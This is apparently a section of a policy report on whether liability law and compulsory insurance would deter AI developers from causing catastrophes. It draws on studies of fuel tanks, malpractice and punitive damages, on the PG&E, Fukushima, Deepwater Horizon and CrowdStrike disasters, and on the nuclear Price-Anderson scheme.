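Gas stations keep fuel in underground tanks, which can leak into water supplies. In many states, a government fund pays for most of the cleanup. When Michigan closed its fund, tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that this kind of switch reduced leaks by more than 20%. They estimate that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years and avoided over $400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

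A private insurer charges more for an old tank that is likely to leak, so the owner can save money by closing or replacing it before it does. Under a state fund that charges everyone much the same, the owner would pay for the new tank and receive almost none of the benefit. The average cleanup cost about $125,000, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*, so preventing even a modest number of leaks could justify substantial spending on tanks.

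This finding is more about how insurers set prices than about whether liability works. Someone was responsible for the cleanup both before and after the switch, but the switch changed how closely each owner's costs followed the risk of its own tanks. The estimate also depends heavily on Michigan, so anything else that changed only there at about the same time could be mistaken for an effect of insurance.

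A companion study, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther's *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), found that fines after a leak do not give small tank owners enough reason to be careful, because they can avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy. Rules that required good tank management, with fines for violations, did not solve the problem either, but insurance could. Boomhower notes that the study used statewide totals, so it cannot show whether individual owners became more careful or the careless ones closed.

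That distinction matters for AI. The danger falls if a developer improves its tests, or if an unsafe developer closes and its engineers and customers move to a safer one, but it may not fall if they move to a company beyond the law's reach. When a Texas driller left, the oil stayed in the ground or a better company pumped it, and no driller in another country could take over the well.

### Defendants that can pay

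Hospitals can usually pay damages, so studies of medical malpractice test whether liability affects care when insolvency is not a threat. Many states cap what juries can award for pain and suffering. Such a cap resembles the limit on what a poor company can lose, because the hospital pays nothing more for suffering beyond the cap.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that these caps were associated with more preventable injuries in hospitals. According to an earlier abstract reprinted by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, the economists compared the change in patient safety in each of five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with the change in states that did not. This comparison controls for nationwide improvements in surgery and lasting differences between states' hospitals, but not for local changes that coincided with the caps.

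This is some of the better evidence that ordinary liability makes solvent defendants more careful. It is weaker evidence about preventing catastrophes, because it shows deterrence only for the milder harm. Injuries rose after the caps but deaths did not, according to Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals. Deaths have many causes besides a hospital's mistakes, so a small effect on them could be hard to detect.

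Other researchers had found less evidence of deterrence. The abstract of a 2015 draft in the University of Chicago Law School's *L&E Workshop* described earlier results on malpractice as weak and often null. Frakes and Jena were surprised by how little direct evidence there was that malpractice law deters doctors. In Jotwell, a journal that recommends new legal scholarship, a review of Zabinski and Black's work called the answer to the wider question of whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

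The evidence for deterrence is weaker for punitive damages. Viscusi (1998), in *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations*, compared the four states without them (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the 46 that had them. He found no evidence of a significant deterrent effect in accident rates, chemical spills, malpractice injuries or the other measures he examined, and concluded that the awards impose costs on companies without making anyone safer.

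The philosopher David Luban published a reply in the same issue of the *Georgetown Law Journal*, and told Multinational Monitor (1999) that he had found "13 critical errors" in Viscusi's argument. Justia's primer *The Costs and Benefits of Tort Liability* calls Viscusi's study the best available on the subject, but warns that he may have found no effect because the data were too limited.

Viscusi's study would likely have found no effect even if punitive damages deter. A national manufacturer that sells the same product in every state faces punitive damages in 46 of them, and will probably not make a more dangerous version for the other four, such as Nebraska. Customers in those four states therefore benefit from the other states' rules. Four states are also too few to reveal a small difference. The study is therefore weak evidence that punitive damages don't deter, though it is a reason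 not to assume that they do. Viscusi also studied punitive damages for ordinary bad conduct, which are far smaller than the near-miss awards that Weil proposes.

More liability could increase deaths. Rubin and Shepherd examined state laws that limited tort suits between 1981 and 2000 and estimated that together the laws were associated with 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, not counting motor vehicle accidents. Caps on damages for pain and suffering were among the laws linked to fewer deaths. One possible reason is that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, so people buy more of them.

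Rubin and Shepherd's result seems to conflict with Zabinski and Black's, but both could be right if liability makes each hospital more careful and also makes some useful products less affordable. Zabinski and Black looked at injuries inside hospitals, while Rubin and Shepherd counted deaths across whole states, so their totals would also reflect any deaths that cheaper products prevented. Rubin and Shepherd's result supports Ramakrishnan's worry about models that refuse to answer medical questions, though states that passed these laws may have differed in other ways that also affected deaths.

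Companies that can pay damages may still fail to take care. Shapira and Zingales (2026) recount in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* how DuPont released the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. They argue that lawsuits, regulators and concern for its reputation all failed to stop one of America's most respected companies. They chose this single case because deterrence failed, so it cannot show how often that happens. But it does show that deterrence can fail for reasons other than insolvency, since a company with plenty of money can still expect victims to take decades to discover the harm and prove its cause.

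### Applying the results to AI catastrophes

The Texas companies are very different from frontier developers, but in Shavell's model the incentive to take care depends on the ratio of assets to potential harm. A driller with $1 million that could cause a $10 million blowout is in the same position as the developer with $500 billion in the epidemic example. The largest developers therefore resemble large drillers when the risk is a $300 million break-in and small drillers when it is an epidemic. The bills in Congress would leave developers in the same situation as most Texas producers before 2001.

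None of these studies tests whether managers respond to a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin as they would to a common expense. Many of the companies studied already had experience with the liability. Akey and Appel read the 1997 annual reports of more than 900 listed parent companies and found that 48% disclosed a cleanup already under way. Managers at those companies could easily see what *Bestfoods* was worth. No AI developer has ever paid for a catastrophe, so managers at AI developers may not believe that their company will.

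Insurers also had plenty of data on leaks from underground fuel tanks. The government estimates that owners report about 6,300 new leaks a year across the United States, so an insurer can learn which tanks to charge more for. If insurers lack such records, an AI developer may learn little from its premium about which precautions are worth buying.

The precautions in these studies were mostly familiar. Drillers already knew how to plug a well with cement, and gas stations knew how to replace a tank. Liability or insurance gave them a reason to spend the money. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence on Weil's hope that strict liability would lead AI developers to invent new precautions. They are more relevant to steps that developers already understand, such as sealing a test network or delaying a release to finish testing.

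The size of the effect in other industries can't be assumed to hold for AI developers either. The 5% to 9% rise in pollution after *Bestfoods* is an average over many plants whose owners were never close to insolvency. A separate federal law continued to regulate waste at working plants, which probably kept the rise smaller. For a lightly regulated developer facing losses ten times its value, the effect could be much larger. It could also be smaller if the developer's managers ignore remote dangers or fear for their own lives.

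Waiting for better data would not help much. Suppose five developers each have a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and a new liability law halves that chance. The probability of getting through 20 years with no catastrophe would be about 90% without the law and about 95% with it, so 20 years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether the law had worked. Economists could learn sooner from smaller incidents, such as agents escaping from tests, if developers had to report all of them. But a fall in those incidents would be evidence of a lower risk of catastrophe only if the same failings cause both.

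## Disasters that cost more than the company could readily pay

Most accidents in the statistical studies cost thousands or millions of dollars. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) and BP each had a disaster that cost tens of billions or more, and official inquiries examined which precautions they had skipped. A software example is CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in July 2024.

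These cases were chosen because a disaster happened, so they cannot show how many disasters liability prevented. But they can show who paid, and whether the skipped precautions were cheap compared with what the companies' owners stood to lose.

### PG&E and the California wildfires

When a power company's equipment starts a fire in California, the company is strictly liable for property damage. Victims have to prove fault only for other losses, such as injuries. California is the only state that applies this rule to privately owned utilities, according to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California’s Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026).

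The rule was milder than it sounds, because a utility that had managed its system prudently could ask the state regulator to let it recover the damages from its customers. In late 2017 the regulator refused to let San Diego's utility charge customers for a 2007 fire. Until then, PG&E's managers had some reason to think that customers would pay for PG&E's fires.

Fires in 2017 and 2018 caused an estimated $30 billion in damages, according to Claims Journal's *PG&E Could Have Prevented Deadly California Fire, State Says* (2019). The deadliest, the Camp Fire, began when a worn hook snapped on a nearly century-old transmission tower. State investigators blamed years of inadequate inspection and maintenance, KQED reported. PG&E's guidelines called for workers to climb the tower and inspect it closely, but they had not, according to KTVU's *PG&E failed to inspect aging tower before deadly Camp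 Fire*.

PG&E was already on criminal probation (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*). One of its gas pipelines had exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. KQED reported that the judge supervising the probation criticized PG&E for paying dividends instead of trimming trees. Money paid out as dividends was also no longer available to compensate future victims.

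PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and agreed to pay about $25.5 billion for fires it had caused. Its shareholders lost most of their investment but kept their shares. Insurers and local governments received cash, but half of the $13.5 billion for individual victims was PG&E stock, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Fire Victim Trust to issue new round of payments*. The victims' compensation therefore depended on PG&E's share price. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) awarded them $19.57 billion and announced that its last payment, in October 2026, would bring the total paid to 71.25% of each award, leaving victims about $5.6 billion short.

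Even the California Public Utilities Commission reduced its penalty. Its *Decision Approving Proposed Settlement Agreement with Modifications* set the penalty at $2.137 billion, but the commission suspended a $200 million fine, leaving the $1.937 billion that CBS News reported.

California then created a $21 billion fund to pay for future fires, half from the shareholders of the three large utilities and half from their customers. To get the fund's full protections, a utility needs a state safety certificate, which requires it to link executives' pay to safety. PG&E had a certificate by March 2022, although the judge had called the company a "continuing menace to California" that January, as Courthouse News reported. In 2025, after another utility's equipment was suspected of starting a fire near Los Angeles, the state approved up to $18 billion more.

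### TEPCO and Fukushima

Japan's nuclear liability law makes power plant operators strictly liable, without limit, for harm from an accident. In 2011 the law required operators to have only ¥120 billion of cover per site, about $1.5 billion at the time. It exempted them from liability after a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" and provided for government help if damages exceeded the cover.

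The tsunami of March 2011 flooded TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. In 2023 Japan's government put the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion, roughly 200 times the cover TEPCO was required to hold. TEPCO had been worth about ¥3.4 trillion before the accident.

The Japanese government refused to apply the natural disaster exception but kept TEPCO from failing. It created a public body to fund TEPCO's compensation payments, and TEPCO, other nuclear companies and their customers are repaying that money over decades. In 2012 the government took control of TEPCO for ¥1 trillion. Shareholders lost most of their money, while bondholders were repaid on schedule. A lender that expects to be repaid even after a disaster has little reason to ask a borrower about safety.

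A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident "manmade". In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at the plant, which stood 10 meters above the sea. Managers chose to have an engineering society study the question further rather than build a wall. TEPCO gave the figure to its regulator four days before the tsunami.

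Shareholders later sued the managers personally. In 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay ¥13.3 trillion, far more than they could pay. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 2025 because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami.

### BP and Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act made BP strictly liable for the cleanup and for other people's losses, but capped what it owed for those losses at $75 million.

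BP eventually took charges of more than $65 billion. The liability cap did not cover cleanup, government penalties or claims under state law, and it did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP waived the cap within weeks, under heavy political pressure, and a judge later found it grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap in any case.

BP could pay because it had been worth about $190 billion. It suspended its dividend and sold tens of billions of dollars of assets. Taxpayers still bore a small part of the cost, because about $15 billion of BP's $20.8 billion settlement with federal and state governments was tax-deductible. A company worth $4 billion that drilled the same well could have paid at most 6% of what BP paid, with or without a liability cap. The House voted to remove the cap that summer, but the Senate did not.

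The presidential commission on the spill blamed poor management at BP and two contractors. Many of their risky choices had saved time and money, including sending home a crew that could have tested the cement sealing the well. The test would have cost up to about $630,000: $128,000 for the test itself, plus as much as 12 hours on a rig that cost about $1 million a day. The blowout cost BP $65 billion, so the test was worth running if it cut the chance of a blowout by just 1 in 100,000. It might not have revealed the problem, but a company that took the risk of such a loss seriously would probably have run it.

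### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike was worth about $80 billion and could have paid that. But its standard contract capped its liability at the fees customers had paid, so they could expect no more than a refund, a lawyer told Business Insider.

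Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and says it lost more than $500 million. It had negotiated its own contract with CrowdStrike in 2022, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects that contract to limit any award to less than $10 million, or under 2% of the claimed loss, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have caught the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. In May 2025, after Delta had withdrawn a product liability claim, a Georgia judge let it pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. The gross negligence claim matters most because courts are often unwilling to let a contract excuse gross negligence. The two sides were still gathering evidence, according to CrowdStrike's quarterly report for the period to April 2026.

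Delayed passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, but their lawsuit also failed. A federal court dismissed it because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services, according to Business Wire's *U.S. District Court Dismisses Class Action Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May. The Act overrides only state law, so a federal AI liability statute could let passengers sue if an AI system caused a future outage.

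Courts also dismissed the suits that shareholders brought on CrowdStrike's behalf against its directors and officers. The company has offered settlements to some customers, but the amounts are immaterial and its insurers will cover them entirely. Its revenue in the quarter was 26% higher than a year earlier.

So customers and their own insurers bore most of the cost. United Airlines says seven of its insurers paid its claim and only Homesite refused, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite says others have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

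CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages, so that an error shows up on a few machines first. It had not paid large damages when it made that change, and probably made it for fear of losing customers. A frontier developer could use the same kind of contract to limit its liability to a bank or an airline that builds on its model, and a new liability law would do little for those businesses unless it overrode the contract. The shipping company in the test case signed no contract, so none would limit its claim.

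### Whether the threat of ruin had made them careful

| | Liability beforehand | Company's value beforehand | Loss | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | Strict for property damage; fault for other losses | About $36 billion | About $30 billion | Shareholders, victims and home insurers |
| TEPCO | Strict and unlimited | About ¥3.4 trillion | ¥23.4 trillion | Shareholders, the state, other utilities and customers |
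| BP | Strict, with a $75 million cap that had exceptions | About $190 billion | More than $65 billion | Mostly BP |
| CrowdStrike | Limited by contract | About $80 billion | $5.4 billion for large US companies | Mostly customers and their insurers |

Of the four companies, only TEPCO had a loss far greater than its value. In Shavell's model, BP's owners had every reason to pay for precautions against the blowout, and PG&E's had nearly as much reason to prevent the fires, unless they expected customers to pay. Inability to pay therefore can't explain most of what the inquiries found at BP and PG&E.

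The limit on what TEPCO could lose may not explain its decision not to build a tsunami wall either. In 2002 a Japanese government panel put the chance of a large tsunami earthquake off any particular stretch of that coast at about 6% over 30 years. Suppose a wall would have cost ¥50 billion, and that one such earthquake in three would have flooded the plant without it. The wall would then have saved society an expected ¥468 billion and TEPCO's owners ¥68 billion. The limit removed 85% of TEPCO's incentive to build the wall, but the owners' expected savings still exceeded its cost. TEPCO's managers doubted the panel's estimate, so they did not build the wall.

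A bill that made sure frontier developers could pay might still fail to deter them if their managers, like those in Japan, doubted that a disaster would happen. AI managers may be harder to convince, because Japan at least had records of past tsunamis.

Paying for smaller disasters had not been enough to change PG&E or BP. PG&E's regulator had penalized it $1.6 billion for San Bruno. BP had set aside more than $2 billion for victims of a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. These sums reflected the harm done and the rules broken, not the larger disasters the companies were risking, so they do not refute Weil's case for much larger awards after near misses. But a company may learn little about one part of its business from a failure in another. San Bruno involved a gas pipeline, for example, while the fires came from power lines.

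Strict liability does not seem to have been decisive in these cases. PG&E had so many violations on record that its victims could probably have proved negligence. The California Earthquake Authority points out that Oregon has no equivalent of California's strict rule, yet the utility PacifiCorp faces very large liability there for fires in 2020. The inquiries mostly found that companies had neglected precautions they already knew about, which negligence law covers well. These cases therefore do not test Weil's argument for strict liability where nobody knows which precautions would work.

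Tohoku Electric faced unlimited liability under the same statute as Fukushima's owner, and its plant survived. Its Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced a tsunami of about 13 meters. The company had built the plant almost 15 meters above the sea, and it shut down safely. Comparing the two plants can't show whether the statute influenced Tohoku Electric, but a study of Fukushima alone would have left Onagawa out.

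### What companies may come to expect from governments

California and Japan both stepped in to keep the power on. BP and CrowdStrike needed no rescue. Congress has capped the nuclear industry's liability for an accident since 1957. A frontier developer could reasonably conclude that governments help when a company is both insolvent and hard to replace.

Help for victims weakens deterrence only if it also reduces what the owners lose. Suppose the owners of the developer with $500 billion think there is an even chance that the government would let them keep $200 billion after an epidemic. They would then expect to lose $400 billion instead of $500 billion, and the biology filter would be worth $200 million a year to them instead of $250 million. California's fund has a similar effect, because it limits what a utility with a safety certificate must repay, even if the utility was imprudent.

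OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 podcast that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort because of the technology's economic importance. After a dispute that November over whether OpenAI wanted public backing for its borrowing, he wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers and that a failing company should be allowed to fail. David Sacks, then at the White House, said there would be no federal bailout for AI because rivals would take a failed developer's place.

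Sacks's argument is plausible today because most businesses can switch to another company's model, whereas a town has only one set of power lines. The argument would weaken if hospitals and the military came to depend on one developer, or if a disaster damaged confidence in all developers at once. Congress could require in a liability bill that shareholders lose everything before a developer receives public money, but a later Congress could waive that condition in an emergency. Neither California nor Japan wiped out the shareholders when it had to decide.

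## Insurance requirements and the market for AI cover

A court can order a developer to pay only after a disaster, when the developer may be unable to. A financial responsibility requirement would make the developer show beforehand that it could pay, by holding insurance, a bond or enough assets. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that American law already requires this of drivers, contractors and nuclear operators. Bonds for Texas oil wells and private insurance for fuel tanks seem to have reduced pollution, but insurers could easily afford the losses in those cases.

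### What insurance adds to liability

In the $5 trillion epidemic example, strict liability made the biology filter worth only $3 million a year to a developer worth $6 billion. If the law also required the developer to buy $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic would make the premium $100 million a year. The filter would halve the premium, saving the developer $50 million a year and bringing the filter's total value to $53 million a year.

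The developer would save that money every year, whether or not a disaster happened. Managers who expect to leave before anything goes wrong would therefore have a reason to buy the filter now. An insurer with $100 billion at stake would also want to check how the company operates. The insurer could send engineers to inspect the test network, or refuse to cover a new model until the developer fixed a flaw.

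If the premium doesn't depend on care, however, insurance weakens deterrence for any harm the developer could have paid for itself. Suppose a developer's tests have a 1% chance a year of causing the $300 million break-in, and better isolation would halve that chance. Isolation would save an uninsured developer $1.5 million a year in expected damages, but it would save nothing for a developer with full cover at a fixed premium. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay part of the loss. If the developer had to pay the first $100 million itself, isolation would save it $500,000 a year.

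The policy limit also has to be somewhere near the possible loss. An insurer that would pay at most $50 million for the epidemic expects to lose $50,000 a year to it, which would not pay for much inspection. Insurers are also limited in what they can cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for private cover, including that losses are accidental, that the largest possible loss is bounded, and that both sides can accept the premium. American property and casualty insurers have roughly $1 trillion of capital in total, which has to cover all hurricanes, fires and car crashes as well as AI.

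Insurance can't make up for weak liability law, because a liability insurer bases its premium on what its customer may owe, not on the harm the customer may cause. If victims could prove only a quarter of their valid claims, the fair premium would fall by three-quarters. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people. An insurer that had to cover only that sum would have little reason to inspect the developer.

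### The case against insurers as regulators

An insurer can profit from careless customers if it charges them enough, so it needs to predict losses more than it needs to prevent them. *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, makes the best-known case for doubting that insurers make their customers safer. According to Trout's summary of the evidence for this view, insurers have underpriced risks to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information.

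*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on Abraham and Schwarcz to explain why this happens. Monitoring is expensive. If one insurer pays to develop a good safety code, its competitors can copy it. Safety research also helps every insurer, so each would rather let another pay for it. Customers may resent safety advice, and an insurer that gives bad advice may be sued for it.

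Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent. Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions about security and seldom enforced their requirements. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, accepts this account but attributes the problems to missing infrastructure, because insurers could not see inside their customers' systems and never pooled data on incidents.

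Better data would only partly solve the problem for catastrophes. An insurer that ignored a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster would have about a 99% chance of going ten years without having to pay for one, and during that time it could undercut any insurer that included the risk in its premiums.

Weil expects competition among insurers to make premiums accurate, since insurers lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose clients if they charge too much. He concedes that this fails for extreme risks, because a claim larger than an insurer's capital would bankrupt it. Trout instead expects that insurers of catastrophic AI risk will have to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, which would leave developers with a single seller. That seller could pay for safety research without helping a rival, and could impose conditions without losing customers.

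Trout is more convincing about very rare losses, but a monopolist has less reason to price accurately or inspect often. To address this, he would regulate premiums or encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The skeptics' evidence is weakest against mutuals, and Trout says even Abraham and Schwarcz treat them as a less contentious case.

Trout has an interest in the matter because he now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI cover. He disclosed this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He did the research for that essay before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

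### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear they would not cover commercial reactors at a price utilities could pay. Congress has renewed it repeatedly, most recently until 2065. The act divides the cost of an accident into layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Private insurers, who pool their capital | $500 million per plant site |
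| Retrospective payments | The owners of all US reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an industry report on insuring AI, puts reactor owners' retrospective payments at about $13 billion, which was the total before a 2023 inflation adjustment raised each reactor's share. Owners have to pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

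The industry can owe at most the total of the two funded layers, about $15.5 billion. If damage exceeds that amount, under the Act Congress will take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public, which could mean using tax money or charging the industry more. In return for the cap, owners can be made to give up their usual defenses after a serious accident, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

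The system has never faced a claim large enough to trigger the retrospective payments. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cost the insurers about $71 million. The Fukushima accident cost roughly ten times what the two layers could provide.

### Whether reactor owners police each other

A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a good reason to care how other owners run their plants. The blogger aashishreddy argues that this is partly why the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and spreads good practice.

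INPO has power over plant owners. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members. Trout recounts that INPO once showed a utility's board and its regulator the warnings that managers had ignored, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The private insurers also send engineers to inspect plants and share their recommendations with the owners.

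However, the history suggests that shared liability deserves less credit for INPO than the blog gives it. Congress introduced retrospective payments in 1975, but the industry founded INPO only in 1979, after Three Mile Island. An owner's share at the time was just $5 million per reactor. Owners probably had more to fear from an angry public and a stricter regulator. Trout himself lists fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation among the reasons for INPO's success.

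Utilities also had little to lose by helping each other, since most had a monopoly in their own area. AI developers compete for the same customers and would have to show their rivals how their safeguards work. Competition may not rule out a mutual, since many of the largest US law firms insure themselves through mutuals (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). But law firms have plenty of ordinary malpractice claims to learn from.

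### Whether the cap is a subsidy

If a reactor accident cost $150 billion, the industry would pay about a tenth and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest. This makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, and critics of the Price-Anderson Act call the difference a subsidy. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at up to $22 million a year for each reactor. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000. Such different estimates suggest how hard it would be to price the risk of an AI disaster, for which there is even less evidence.

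The cap also weakens the incentive to take care. A reactor owner whose carelessness caused a huge accident would owe the same retrospective share per reactor as owners who had no part in it. The careless owner would still lose its own plant, which is a strong incentive to be careful, but an AI developer whose model started an epidemic might keep all its data centers.

Trout defends liability caps by arguing that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. If the law sets the cap well above what companies could pay and requires them to insure up to it, victims get more and companies have more reason to take care. He also argues that without a cap, developers could not afford the premiums. He thinks raising the cap above about $200 billion would mostly lead developers to scale back rather than take more care.

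His argument works for small developers but fails for the largest. The table shows how much the biology filter would be worth each year if developers' liability were capped, they were insured up to the cap, and their premiums exactly matched their own risk.

| Value of developer | Strict liability, no cap or insurance | Cap of $200 billion | Cap of $15.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $3 million | $100 million | $7.75 million |
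| $500 billion | $250 million | $100 million | $7.75 million |
| $3 trillion | $1.5 billion | $100 million | $7.75 million |

Copying the nuclear liability limits would remove most of the incentive that liability now gives the leading developers. Even a $200 billion cap, which may have looked generous in 2024, is well below investors' current valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Congress could avoid this by requiring a minimum amount of insurance without capping liability, though insurers might then find the risk harder to limit.

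### Proposals for frontier developers

Trout's nuclear-style plan would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else could be sued. This reduces litigation and lets insurers commit all their capital to one policy instead of spreading it over the developer, the cloud company and every business that used the model. But a bank would also lose the reason the AI LEAD Act gives it to ask about a small developer's finances.

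Compulsory insurance might also restrain the overconfident developers that lawsuits deter least, because insurers set premiums by their own estimates of the danger and tend to charge more when those estimates are uncertain.

By December 2025, Trout preferred a narrower rule that would require cover only for catastrophes, since customers and ordinary liability already give developers reason to prevent smaller harms. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so no outsider has a reason to check the parent's safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

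In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist, who all work for AIUC, propose a mutual for frontier developers. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because they seldom lead to an expert investigation of what went wrong.

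A mutual improves safety only if it can make its members follow its safety rules. Suppose five developers share losses equally, and one of them could isolate its test network better. In the earlier example of a $100 billion cyberattack, this saved $50 million a year in expected damages. A solvent developer outside the mutual would get the whole saving, but a member would get only $10 million, and the other four would get $40 million between them. If isolation cost $20 million, the member wouldn't choose to pay for it, but the other four would gain from forcing it to.

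In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist point to the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But its members were insuring their own houses. Most victims of an AI disaster would not belong to the mutual, so its members would care about the victims' losses only to the extent that the law made members pay for them.

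Other proposals keep more of the nuclear scheme's structure. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also proposes that the government absorb losses larger than the private sector can bear. In exchange, the government could demand security measures, disclosure or contributions. According to that report, the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest net profit.

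Gabriel Weil would require more cover for models with more potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). A developer whose agent could break into power companies would need far more insurance than a startup whose model could do little harm. One weakness is that a developer might avoid tests that could reveal a dangerous capability and raise its premiums. Weil responds that insurers would charge more for a model they could not evaluate. He would have policies last a year and cover the whole company, with a new assessment whenever the developer began a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights.

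He does not claim that private insurers could cover the worst cases. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, he notes, and no pool of private capital could pay that. For losses of this size, he suggests making all frontier developers share the cost, adding public money, and using the punitive damages he proposes for near misses. He would also make insurers publish their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes adding catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The world's catastrophe bonds totaled little more than $50 billion in 2025 and mostly covered storms and earthquakes.

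### The government as insurer of last resort

Trout's proposed fee, which the government would charge before each large training run, does not require private capital. If experts put the chance of the $5 trillion epidemic at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $500 million. He would survey the experts regularly and include the developers among them.

Developers would want to give low estimates, so he would leave out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee. He would also pay people for answers that are more common than the other respondents predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty as long as people expect most of the others to be honest. But if the experts share a mistaken view of the danger, they can all answer honestly and the fee will still be wrong.

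The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that several developers support. Under the usual formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get nothing extra.

Because developers pay before training, the scheme could in principle address even human extinction. But whether it would make developers more careful depends on details that Trout does not specify. He criticizes the government's old nuclear fees because they depended only on a plant's power output, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. Yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, and his sample survey question covers only that. Unless the survey also covered safeguards, a developer would pay the same fee with or without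 the biology filter.

### What developers can buy in 2026

Ordinary insurers are moving to exclude AI from their cover. Allen reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January, and by July the company that writes them was drafting more for AI agents.

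The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 were covered, 9 had limited cover and 90 had none. Ordinary liability policies still cover bodily injury and damage to physical property from AI defects.

Exclusions can help deterrence in some ways. A rich developer without insurance bears its own losses, and a business that can't insure its use of AI may demand a safer model. The worst arrangement is a policy that covers AI without mentioning it, because the insurer has not charged for the risk and the customer saves nothing by reducing it. Allen cites the AIUC report's estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies.

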